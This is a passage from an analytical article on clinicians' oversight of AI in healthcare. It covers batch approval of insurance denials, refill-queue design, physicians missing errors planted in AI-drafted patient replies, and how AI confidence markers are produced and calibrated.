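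The court has scheduled the case for trial on 30 November 2027. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the lawyers reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the members to ask the court to let them represent a wider class. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

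California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make that decision, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer.

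California already required a licensed professional to make such denials, and the members suing Cigna rely on that older rule. The new law is more explicit about software and what the professional must consider. It also makes Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" largely irrelevant for the insurers it covers, because "other software tool" is broad enough to include code matching. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) confirms that the rules also apply to retrospective review, which takes place after treatment.

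The law doesn't set a minimum review time or ban bulk signatures. A doctor could read 50 histories and then sign 50 denials with one click. Enforcing the rule would require records of what the doctor opened as well as what the doctor signed. The law also restricts only denials, so software may still approve a claim by itself. That makes sense for insurance, where a wrong approval mostly costs money, but it would be a poor model for refills, where a wrong approval can put a patient in hospital.

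### The missing experiment

The PxDx records are evidence of how fast doctors can sign denials when a system allows it, but they don't show how many wrong denials those doctors would have stopped by handling the claims one at a time. Measuring that would require an experiment in which clinicians review the same AI recommendations, including planted errors, with and without a batch control, and researchers count the errors that get through. No such experiment seems to have been published.

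In one of the six arrangements that Lawton and colleagues simulated in the UK, the AI dealt with the patient outside the consultation room and the clinician later approved or vetoed its decision. This resembles part of batch approval, but each clinician took part in only three mock consultations and had no long list to work through. The case against batch approval of AI recommendations therefore rests on reasoning about effort and on examples such as PxDx, and the size of the effect is unknown.

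### When "accept" is already selected

Some of the same risks arise without a select-all button when a queue opens with "approve" already marked on every row. The doctor changes the exceptions and submits the rest, so an item needs individual action only if the doctor rejects it.

Preselecting "approve" matters most for items the doctor never reaches. Suppose a phone call interrupts the doctor after item 120, and they come back, forget where they were and press submit. If nothing was preselected, the last 80 items stay undecided and somebody has to return to them, but if "approve" was preselected, all 80 are approved. At an error rate of 2%, they would contain one or two wrong refills on average. In the record, these 80 approvals would look the same as the first 120.

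Preselecting "reject" would stop those errors but leave about 78 patients without a refill they should have had. Leaving the choice blank avoids both problems but adds one click per item. A system could also preselect approval only for requests that pass fixed checks, although this would be only as safe as the checks themselves. Penn Medicine similarly lets nurses filter for refills that satisfy every rule.

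### When rejecting takes more work

A queue can also leave the choice open but make one answer slower. The doctor might accept with one click, while rejecting opens a box for entering a reason. If writing each reason takes 30 seconds, writing reasons for ten rejected refills takes five minutes, enough time for nearly seven full checks.

A doctor who has seen a dangerously low sodium result will write a reason for rejecting the recommendation. Errors are more likely to get through when the doctor has only a vague worry and could either look further or let it go. Requiring a written reason can discourage careless rejections of good advice, and it gives the developers something to learn from. But if doctors have to give reasons only when they disagree, the queue collects no information about why they agreed.

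*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports an effect from this kind of imbalance. The researchers built a screen for psychologists to review an AI's estimates of depression and post-traumatic stress, and tested it with simulated clinicians. They used 276 recorded interviews to run 480,000 simulated cases across 48 combinations of screen design, time limit and clinician type. Adding what they call a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's estimates by 22.9 percentage points.

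Accepting the AI's estimate still took one click, and the extra step applied only when the simulated clinician wanted to override it. The result is therefore about making disagreement harder, and doesn't suggest that asking clinicians to confirm an acceptance would make them accept more.

It also follows almost directly from how Cenacchi and colleagues programmed the clinicians. For each case, the program gives every possible action a probability and picks one at random. If it picks an override whose probability is below a cut-off, γ, it changes the override into an acceptance. Nothing ever changes in the other direction. So, for any given case,

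gain in acceptance = total probability of the overrides that fall below γ

If the program gives acceptance a probability of 0.7 and an override 0.3, the clinician accepts 70% of the time without the extra step. Adding the step raises that rate to 100% if γ is 0.35, because every override becomes an acceptance, but leaves it at 70% if γ is 0.25. The effect of the extra click therefore depends on the γ that the researcher chooses, and the paper doesn't give the value that produced the 22.9 points.

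The simulation therefore could not have shown that the extra step reduced acceptance. Its large number of cases makes the average precise, but adds no evidence about how a psychologist would respond to the click. In the simulation, 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, far faster than a human would work. Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinicians are simple, and recommend labelling the results as simulated and following them with small trials with real clinicians.

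Higher acceptance would not necessarily be an improvement. The program chooses an action from the AI's estimates and the clinician's settings, whether or not the AI is right, so the extra step suppresses both good and bad overrides. In two of the three clinician types, it cut the overrides that raised a patient's severity by two to three points. The paper counts this as less unnecessary escalation, but some of those patients could have been sicker than the AI estimated.

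Cenacchi and colleagues also point to studies of electronic health records in which asking doctors to justify an exception reduced inappropriate prescribing. Those studies are better evidence that small amounts of effort influence real clinicians. There, though, the extra effort fell on a choice that the designers had good reason to discourage. In a queue of AI recommendations, nobody knows in advance which rejections are mistakes. (Putting the effort on accepting instead is one of the proposed remedies, which a later section examines.)

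### A counter of items remaining

A counter shows the doctor how many refills are left, perhaps beside a clock, without changing the effort each one takes. If the doctor has spent 15 minutes fully checking the first 20 refills, the remaining 180 can have fewer than 12 seconds each. The counter makes that shortage of time obvious, and approving refills is the easiest way to bring the number down.

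The errors most likely to be missed are those that take longest to find, especially late in the list. The counter of remaining items drops by one whether a clinician spends two minutes checking a complicated patient or one second approving a recommendation. Cigna's medical directors received a similar count, a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. ProPublica's report doesn't establish that the scorecards made anyone less careful. A count can also be useful for planning, since a doctor who knows at the start that there are 200 items might ask a colleague to take half.

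### Which item comes first

The order of the list matters most when the doctor will run out of time. Suppose the AI sorts the 200 refills by how likely they are to need attention, and three of the four errors land in the top 50. The doctor can check those 50 properly in about 38 minutes and should catch an average of 2.4 errors, or 60% of all four, compared with 26% when the doctor picks items at random.

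The fourth error is now harder to catch. It is among 150 items, with about 12 minutes left to review them all. Nearly all of these items are correct, which makes the few errors easier to miss. Labeling the group something like "routine" would also make it an obvious candidate for batch approval. The chlorthalidone refill would probably be in this group. Grouping by the AI's confidence carries the same risk, and also depends on how good the confidence marker is.

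Imaging worklists differ a little because the radiologist expects to read every scan eventually. If the AI misses a bleed and leaves the scan near the bottom of the list, the main harm from the ordering is delay, provided the radiologist reads the last scan as carefully as the first.

Queues can also group items by type, and the evidence on this from mammography is more encouraging. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that screening experts got faster during a sitting without detecting a smaller share of cancers. Working through similar cases without interruption may help a reader settle into the task and judge what is normal. But the study did not compare grouped with scattered reading, so we can't conclude from it that grouping caused the improvement.

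These experts read in batches but still examined each woman's images and made a separate decision about her. A refill queue could copy that by grouping all the diuretics, so that the doctor looks for the same blood results each time but still reads each refill before approving it. If that cut a full check from 45 seconds to 30, the doctor could check 100 refills in 50 minutes instead of 66 refills, and the expected catch rate would rise from 26% to 40%. The size of the time saving is a guess.

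## How errors pass through ready-made drafts of patient messages

In a 2025 experiment, primary care doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts that researchers asked them to edit. Errors in drafted messages should be easier to stop than errors in refill requests, which need little more than a yes or no from the doctor. Clinicians can rewrite every word of a draft, and in the hospital systems described below, they open drafts one at a time, without a select-all button.

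### From the patient's question to the reply

Patients write through a portal, the hospital's secure messaging site. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, that uses two language models to draft replies. The first sorts each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork), each with its own instructions. The second, GPT-4, writes a reply from those instructions, the message and some facts from the chart, such as the patient's age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. At UC San Diego Health, a draft usually appeared within a minute (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*).

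The clinician clicks one button to start from the draft or another to start from a blank page, then edits and sends the reply. Unlike a preselected approval, a draft isn't sent until the clinician acts. But, as in a refill queue, a clinician who starts from the draft sees an answer before forming their own and needs a reason to change it.

That reason may be elsewhere in the record. A Groningen patient who had recently had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which can take three weeks. That advice looked sensible to anyone who didn't know what the test was for. The physician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, and advised waiting until four weeks after the virus.

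How much the clinician has to look up depends on what the model received. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined a setting where the model had access to medications but not clinic notes. If the patient taking chlorthalidone asked whether to keep taking it, such a model could find the drug on her list and draft a reassuring reply. The clinician would have to open the discharge note to find out that a hospital doctor had stopped it.

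### Four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

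- One draft misspelled the name of a medicine. A doctor could catch this by reading closely, or by comparing the name with the patient's medication list.
- Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Neither the patient's message nor the chart would expose this error. The doctor had to know the current guidance or look it up.
- The third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The warning was in the symptoms, so a doctor could catch it by reading the patient's message and asking what the most dangerous explanation might be.
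- The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Both conditions can cause vomiting and stomach pain. Unusual thirst and frequent urination point to diabetes, and a blood sugar test would quickly show whether the child needed emergency care.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, the most dangerous error, so physicians missed it more often than average. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one with its error intact.

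Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the message but left the error in.

The effort of opening the chart can't explain most of this, because the signs of the clot and of the ketoacidosis were in the patients' own accounts. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani draw on earlier research to suggest that clinicians may be subject to automation bias, may read a draft as confirming what they already think, and may have difficulty considering other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the screen. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

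After the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. These ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and a physician who missed the errors in the other four would have thought all 18 were fine. But a hospital therefore can't use clinicians' opinions of the tool to find out whether they are catching its errors.

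The experiment was small and the patients were fictitious. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis without one, though some probably would have. Errors were also common, appearing in four of the 18 drafts. The prevalence effect suggests that physicians might miss a larger share if errors were rarer, although in their own practice they would also know some of the patients.

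### What drafts leave out

The two most dangerous drafts were wrong largely because of what they left out. In a separate test of AI tools that write notes of clinic visits, Biro and Ratwani found that omissions were the most common errors. They point out that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content. An editor can check each sentence in a draft but has to think of missing information unprompted.

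Drafts are especially likely to lack questions. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared language models' drafts with clinicians' own replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. For three small models given no special guidance, the figures were 2% and 5%. Those models' drafts included a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians' replies. Training on examples built around these themes brought the models much closer to the clinicians, and 29% of their drafts then included questions about symptoms.

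*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Dartmouth's July announcement of the same study, gives an example. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet, while the physician asked if she could be pregnant. A clinician could spend a long time editing the draft's wording without thinking to ask about pregnancy.

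The announcement describes a portal that already uses AI, but the paper says the researchers could not use their models for live messages. The paper's 146,000 conversations are patient messages paired with replies that clinicians wrote between 2020 and 2024. The researchers trained their models on nearly all of these conversations and tested them on a few hundred messages.

To estimate how much editing a draft would need, the researchers had a model match each sentence of a clinician's reply to the draft. Matched text could stay, unmatched text in the draft would have to go, and unmatched sentences in the reply would have to be added. The score combines two shares:

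*P* = share of the draft that could stay

*R* = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered

score = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as about a quarter less editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. So clinicians differ a great deal in what they would write, and a draft with a low score isn't necessarily wrong. The method probably overstates how much clinicians would edit in practice, because it assumes they would turn the draft into exactly the reply they had in mind.

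### Low use limits the damage

An error in a draft can reach a patient this way only if the clinician uses the draft. If *u* is the share of drafts that clinicians use, *e* the share of those that contain a serious error, and *c* the catch rate, then

faulty replies per 1,000 drafts = 1,000 × *u* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers live pilots in which clinicians typically used between 12% and 36% of drafts. It also includes a simulation in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. With that error rate, 20% use and the one-third catch rate from the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about nine dangerous replies would go out per 1,000 drafts. At 80% use, about 37 would. These figures only illustrate the formula, since they combine separate studies and GPT-4 is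 an old model. They also assume that clinicians choose drafts without regard to quality.

Clinicians seem to avoid the worst drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford Health Care. The checker flagged 1,025 errors, but only 36 were in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used. A random selection of 132 drafts would have contained about 86 flagged errors. Clinicians may also have corrected some of the 36 before sending.

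The errors that led clinicians to discard drafts were mostly easy to see, such as the wrong patient's name, an unanswered question or a lack of empathy. Failures to send a patient for more urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts they used than in the ones they discarded. The largest such difference was 1.1 percentage points, and the evidence is weak because the used drafts contained only 36 errors. The checker was also unreliable, because its detailed findings matched a physician's in only half of 100 test messages. Still, one would expect this pattern from Biro's experiment, where physicians missed a generic reply to an emergency.

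Clinicians may also use drafts when they are least able to judge them. One UC San Diego physician reported using them most when covering for colleagues, whose patients the physician knew less well. A doctor who is covering can't rely on memory to notice that a draft doesn't fit the patient.

Low use of drafts protects patients less as the drafts become more attractive. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies from two newer systems above the drafts built into Epic, a widely used health record system, and thought the newer replies would need less editing. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. More complete drafts might well omit fewer warnings. But if obvious flaws decline faster than clinical errors, clinicians will use more drafts and have fewer cues that something is wrong. The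 comparison covered only 51 selected messages and did not measure safety.

### Why reading takes longer and writing takes less time

In the UC San Diego study, which began in 2023, researchers randomly assigned 52 physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, a change that could be due to chance.

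The Groningen study followed 100 clinicians for 16 weeks in 2024 and separated the replies by how clinicians began them. Clinicians started 529 of 919 replies from the draft, but only 227 of those replies matched the draft by 10% or more on one measure of word overlap. The table gives median times in seconds, so the first two columns do not add up to the third.

| How the reply began | Reading | Writing | Total |
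|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, match of 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, match below 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |

A clinician with a draft has to read both the patient's message and the draft, then decide whether to use the draft. The clinician then has less to type, even though replies that kept more of the draft were longer (54 words, compared with 34 for replies written from scratch). Reading took 19 seconds longer and writing took 14 seconds less, so the total time was about the same. Clinicians who opened the draft and then replaced nearly all of it spent extra time on both reading and writing.

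New York University researchers found a small time saving in a larger study of over 55,000 messages. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds when clinicians started from a draft and 355 seconds when they started from scratch, a difference of about 7%. But they chose the draft only 19.4% of the time, perhaps for the easier messages. Even if each draft they used did save 24 seconds, spending about six seconds looking at each draft they did not use would cancel the saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no response.

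The time saved also differs between jobs. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot in which support staff saved 23 seconds per response and clinicians saved three. In another pilot covered by the same review, clinicians spent as long on messages as before but felt less burdened, perhaps because starting from a draft is less tiring.

The Dartmouth researchers haven't yet measured how long clinicians spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the text. A hospital that wants to save time therefore has reason to want fewer edits. But checking a draft also takes time, and few edits could mean that clinicians have stopped checking.

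### What similarity can and can't show

Studies of drafts often measure how closely the sent reply matches the draft. In the 227 Groningen replies that kept more of the draft, the overlap was 86% on one standard score. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that the varied use and editing they observed point to safe use, but they measured words and time, not errors.

A close match between the draft and the sent reply shows at most that the clinician found the draft acceptable. Like a high approval rate, it doesn't show that the clinician checked anything, and it probably doesn't show that they would have written the same reply themselves. Replies that Groningen clinicians wrote from scratch overlapped with the unused draft by only 16%, and in the Dartmouth comparison even two clinicians' replies had little content in common. Replies based on a draft match it more closely partly because clinicians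 pick drafts they like, but very likely also because the draft shapes what they write.

Heavy editing doesn't prove that a clinician checked the draft either. In Biro's experiment, some physicians edited every faulty draft and still left the error in. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, and much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Such edits can help the patient, but a doctor can make them without checking the medical advice. Telling the model what to change took the ophthalmologists less effort than editing the text themselves, but it introduced errors.

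The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. Correcting a misspelled drug name changes one word. Adding "take your child to the emergency department now" to a note about stomach viruses could save a life while leaving every word of the original draft in place. One draft at UC San Diego included an offer to prescribe a higher dose of a medicine that the patient's pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept most of the draft's pleasantries but replaced the offer with a concern about the strength of the dose and its side effects. Much of that reply would count as unchanged in an overlap score, although the physician had clearly thought about it.

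The two standard measures of match can also give very different scores for the same replies. The 302 Groningen replies that scored below 10% on one measure had a median score of 58% on the other.

By default, UC San Diego's drafts included a line stating that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. A physician who sent a draft without editing it would also send this misleading statement, unless they deleted it.

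As with refills, review times don't settle whether clinicians check the drafts. The Groningen drafts that clinicians made most use of had a median length of 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That accounts for most of the extra 19 seconds of reading and leaves little time to look anything up. But the hospital's software measured reading time from the clinician's last view of the message, so if a doctor read the message, spent two minutes in the chart and then came back to reply, those two minutes may not have counted.

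## How a confidence marker is made and which errors it misses

Developers have four main ways to produce the number behind a confidence marker. Each measures something different, so the method affects how well the marker helps a doctor decide which items to open.

### A classifier's probability

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as the drug shown in a photograph. It gives every drug a raw score and then turns the scores into probabilities:

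probability of drug A = exp(score of A) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all drugs

If three drugs score 5, 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of about 94%, which the screen can show as the AI's confidence.

The probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever is in the photograph. If the bottle holds a new generic tablet that is not among the model's categories, the model still divides the 100% between the drugs that are, and may give a very high figure to one that the tablet resembles. The figure only compares those drugs with one another, so it doesn't measure whether the photograph looks like anything in the training data.

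Language models work in a similar way. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give each possible next token a probability. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), these probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human feedback. Some companies don't release the probabilities, so a hospital that buys a model may not be able to see them.

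### Fifty predictions for one bottle

A single probability can look reliable even when a slightly different version of the model would have given another answer. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from University of Michigan researchers that tries to show this uncertainty to pharmacists checking dispensed pills. The model identifies the drug in a photograph of the bottle's contents, and the software compares that drug with the one on the prescription. A technique called dropout randomly switches off some of the model's connections, so the same photograph gives a slightly different result each time the model runs.

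The software runs each photograph 50 times and plots the 50 probabilities that the pills match the prescription. A green peak means that the runs agreed, while a flat spread of several colours means that they didn't. The researchers chose 50 to balance computing cost against an accurate picture of the spread. (The next section describes how pharmacists responded to the chart.)

All 50 runs come from one network trained on one set of images, so they can all make the same mistake. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the images came from a single mail-order pharmacy, where a robot photographed each bottle after filling it. The set contained 432,734 images, but the number per drug product ranged from three to 12,105. The model is more likely to be wrong about a product with three images, or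 about a photograph taken under different lighting in a local pharmacy. The chart may show uncertainty in those cases, but it isn't guaranteed to. The researchers also excluded blurry photographs from their trial, so it provides little evidence of how the chart behaves on poor images.

The model identified 98.46% of images correctly. The average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so at that accuracy the model would misidentify about 19 a week. Most of these errors would be false alarms, because most bottles hold the right drug and a wrong identification makes them look like a mismatch.

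### Asking the same question twenty times

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A developer can ask the model the same question 20 times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence marker. If 18 of the 20 answers recommend renewing a prescription, the marker reads 90%.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures consistency, and a model can consistently give the wrong answer. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) put 94 quiz cases to four models 20 times each. Taking the majority answer did not improve the performance of Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, perhaps because it tended to repeat its errors. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible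 reasoning* found that confidence based on agreement was too high on clinical problems that models often got wrong, even for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the best models it tested.

Repeating a case is also slow. In the ultrasound study, GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and nearly half an hour to answer it 20 times. About ten repeats gave most of the benefit. A hospital could prepare refill recommendations overnight, but a patient's message usually needs a draft reply sooner.

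In the chlorthalidone case, the extra computing would not help, because all 20 answers would draw on the same outdated pharmacy record and would probably recommend renewal.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method is to prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any language model and gives a number that a clinician can read at once. But the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its answer, and the number may be only weakly related to the probabilities inside the model.

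In one test in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), a small version of Llama 3 stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. Older models sometimes barely varied their stated confidence. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the children's wrist X-rays it read. Its average confidence was 90 whether it was right or wrong.

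*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared several ways of asking models how confident they were in their answers to questions about medical images, and none consistently improved calibration. Repeated sampling did better overall but required more computation.

### Measuring calibration

If a marker is well calibrated, nine in ten of the recommendations marked 90% are correct. The usual measure of how far a marker falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort items into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more items:

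ECE = sum over bands of (*m* ÷ *n*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here *m* is the number of items in the band and *n* is the total. This invented example has 1,000 recommendations in three bands.

| Average confidence | Items | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 582 | 97% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 65% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 15 | 1.5 |

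The ECE is 4.2 percentage points, which papers usually write as 0.042. It treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, although overconfidence is normally worse in a review queue. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the result also depends on where researchers draw the bands. They prefer the Brier score, which needs no bands. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, and one at 55% adds 0.30.

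The Brier score and ECE can favour different models. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, which tested models on blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056) but Gemini had a much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). A vendor's claim that a product is "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless the vendor names the measure used.

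### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An AI that marked all 1,000 items above as 87.2% would have an ECE of zero, because 872 of them are right, but its marker would not help clinicians choose which items to check.

To help clinicians decide whether to approve or check a recommendation, a marker has to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A marker can score 1 and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving 61% confidence to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one.

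A doctor with 50 minutes to review 200 refills mostly needs a marker that separates right recommendations from wrong ones, to decide which charts to open. Calibration matters more to whoever sets the confidence level above which recommendations can go through unread, because that person needs to know how many errors to expect among them.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, and its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87. Both were reasonably well calibrated, so a test of calibration alone would have missed most of the difference. For the other eight models, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61.

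No method was best for every model in the ultrasound study. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of answers that agreed with the majority had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.53 for the confidence the model stated with its first answer. The two measures were nearly equal for GPT-5 (0.74 and 0.72), and stated confidence did slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.71 against 0.67). Han and colleagues also tried multiplying how often an answer appeared by the average confidence the model gave it. This combined score did best for three of the four models, but they devised and tested it on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

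### What a green badge hides

Many screens would show a colour instead of a percentage. The designer picks two cut-offs. Recommendations with a percentage above the higher one are marked green, those below the lower one red, and the rest amber.

Suppose a queue has 1,000 items, 800 marked green and 200 marked amber. The AI is correct on 99% of the green items and 90% of the amber ones, so it makes 8 errors in the green group and 20 in the amber. A clinician who approves all the green items in bulk without checking them lets through 8 of the 28 errors, or 29%.

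If the clinician then fully checks every amber item and catches four errors in five, as in the earlier example, they will catch 16 errors and miss 12, a catch rate of 57% for two and a half hours of checking. Checking all 1,000 items would catch about 80% but take twelve and a half hours. Whether saving ten hours justifies the lower catch rate depends on what the eight green errors are.

Suppose the AI's accuracy on green items falls to 97% because a pharmacy changed suppliers, new treatment guidelines came out, or the vendor updated the model.

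| AI's accuracy on green items | Green errors | Amber errors | Share of errors passed by bulk approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 97% | 24 | 20 | 55% |

Three times as many errors now go through unread, and the catch rate has fallen from 57% to 36%. The clinician has no way to notice, because there are still 800 green badges and the amber items, the only ones the clinician checks, are wrong as often as before.

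The usual calibration measure, ECE, would also barely change. If the green items had an average confidence of 99% and the amber items 90%, the ECE would rise from zero to only 0.016. That is lower than any language model's ECE in this section, even though errors among the green items would have tripled. A hospital that plans to approve green items in bulk should therefore measure the green band's error rate separately. As with the refills earlier, finding no mistakes in 50 checks would not rule out an error rate of 3%.

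The results on the licensing-exam questions show a comparable split in real data. Bentegeac and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. When they used token probability, 98% of the answers above the cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. The answers above the cut-off made up roughly 72% of all answers and included 13% of the errors. When they used stated confidence, 95% of the answers above the cut-off were right, and those answers included 26% of the errors. The researchers tested each cut-off on the same questions they had used to choose it, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results.

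For GPT-4o, the best cut-off for token probability was so high that it rounded to 100%. A designer who gave a green badge to every answer above 95% would have marked many doubtful answers green. Cut-offs have to come from data on the particular model and task, because 95% may mean something quite different in another system.

A badge also hides differences between items of the same colour. Of the 800 green items, the AI might get 400 right 99.8% of the time and the other 400 right 98.2% of the time. The average would still be 99%, but nine tenths of the errors among green items would be in the less certain half. A clinician with 20 minutes to spare would do best to check items in that half, which they could find if the queue showed percentages instead of identical green badges.

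Raising the cut-off makes the green band safer but gives the clinician more to check. If only 500 items stayed green, with two errors among them, the clinician would have to check 500 amber items, which would take over six hours. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) discuss the same trade-off for models that withhold low-confidence answers and conclude that no single cut-off suits every use.

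### Likely to be wrong, or dangerous if wrong

A confidence marker shows how likely the AI is to be right, but a reviewer also needs to know how much harm an error would do. Suppose the marker shows 99% for renewing a blood thinner and 90% for renewing a moisturising cream. Suppose also that a missed error does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes of a doctor's time for the blood thinner, and 20 minutes for the cream. The expected harm of approving each one unread is then 100 minutes for the blood thinner (1% of 10,000) and 2 minutes for the cream (10% of 20). The blood thinner is 50 times more worth checking, even though its higher confidence gives it the green badge.

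Errors within a single task can also differ in severity. If the pill-checking model wrongly accepts a bottle, a patient may take the wrong drug, but if it wrongly rejects one, the pharmacist rechecks correct pills. Lester and colleagues argue that the extra checks are worth it to avoid the wrong drug. On that view, 95% confidence is less reassuring when the AI recommends accepting a bottle than when it recommends rejecting one.

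Colour makes these signals easy to mix up. Red might mean that the AI is unsure, that the drug is dangerous or, as on Penn Medicine's refill screen, that the request failed a rule. A clinician who uses two systems could easily apply one system's meaning of red to the other. A queue could avoid some of this confusion by using colour only for severity and showing confidence as a number.

### How well language models rate their medical answers

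Boie and colleagues asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they prompted the model again to rate how certain the answer was.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
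| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

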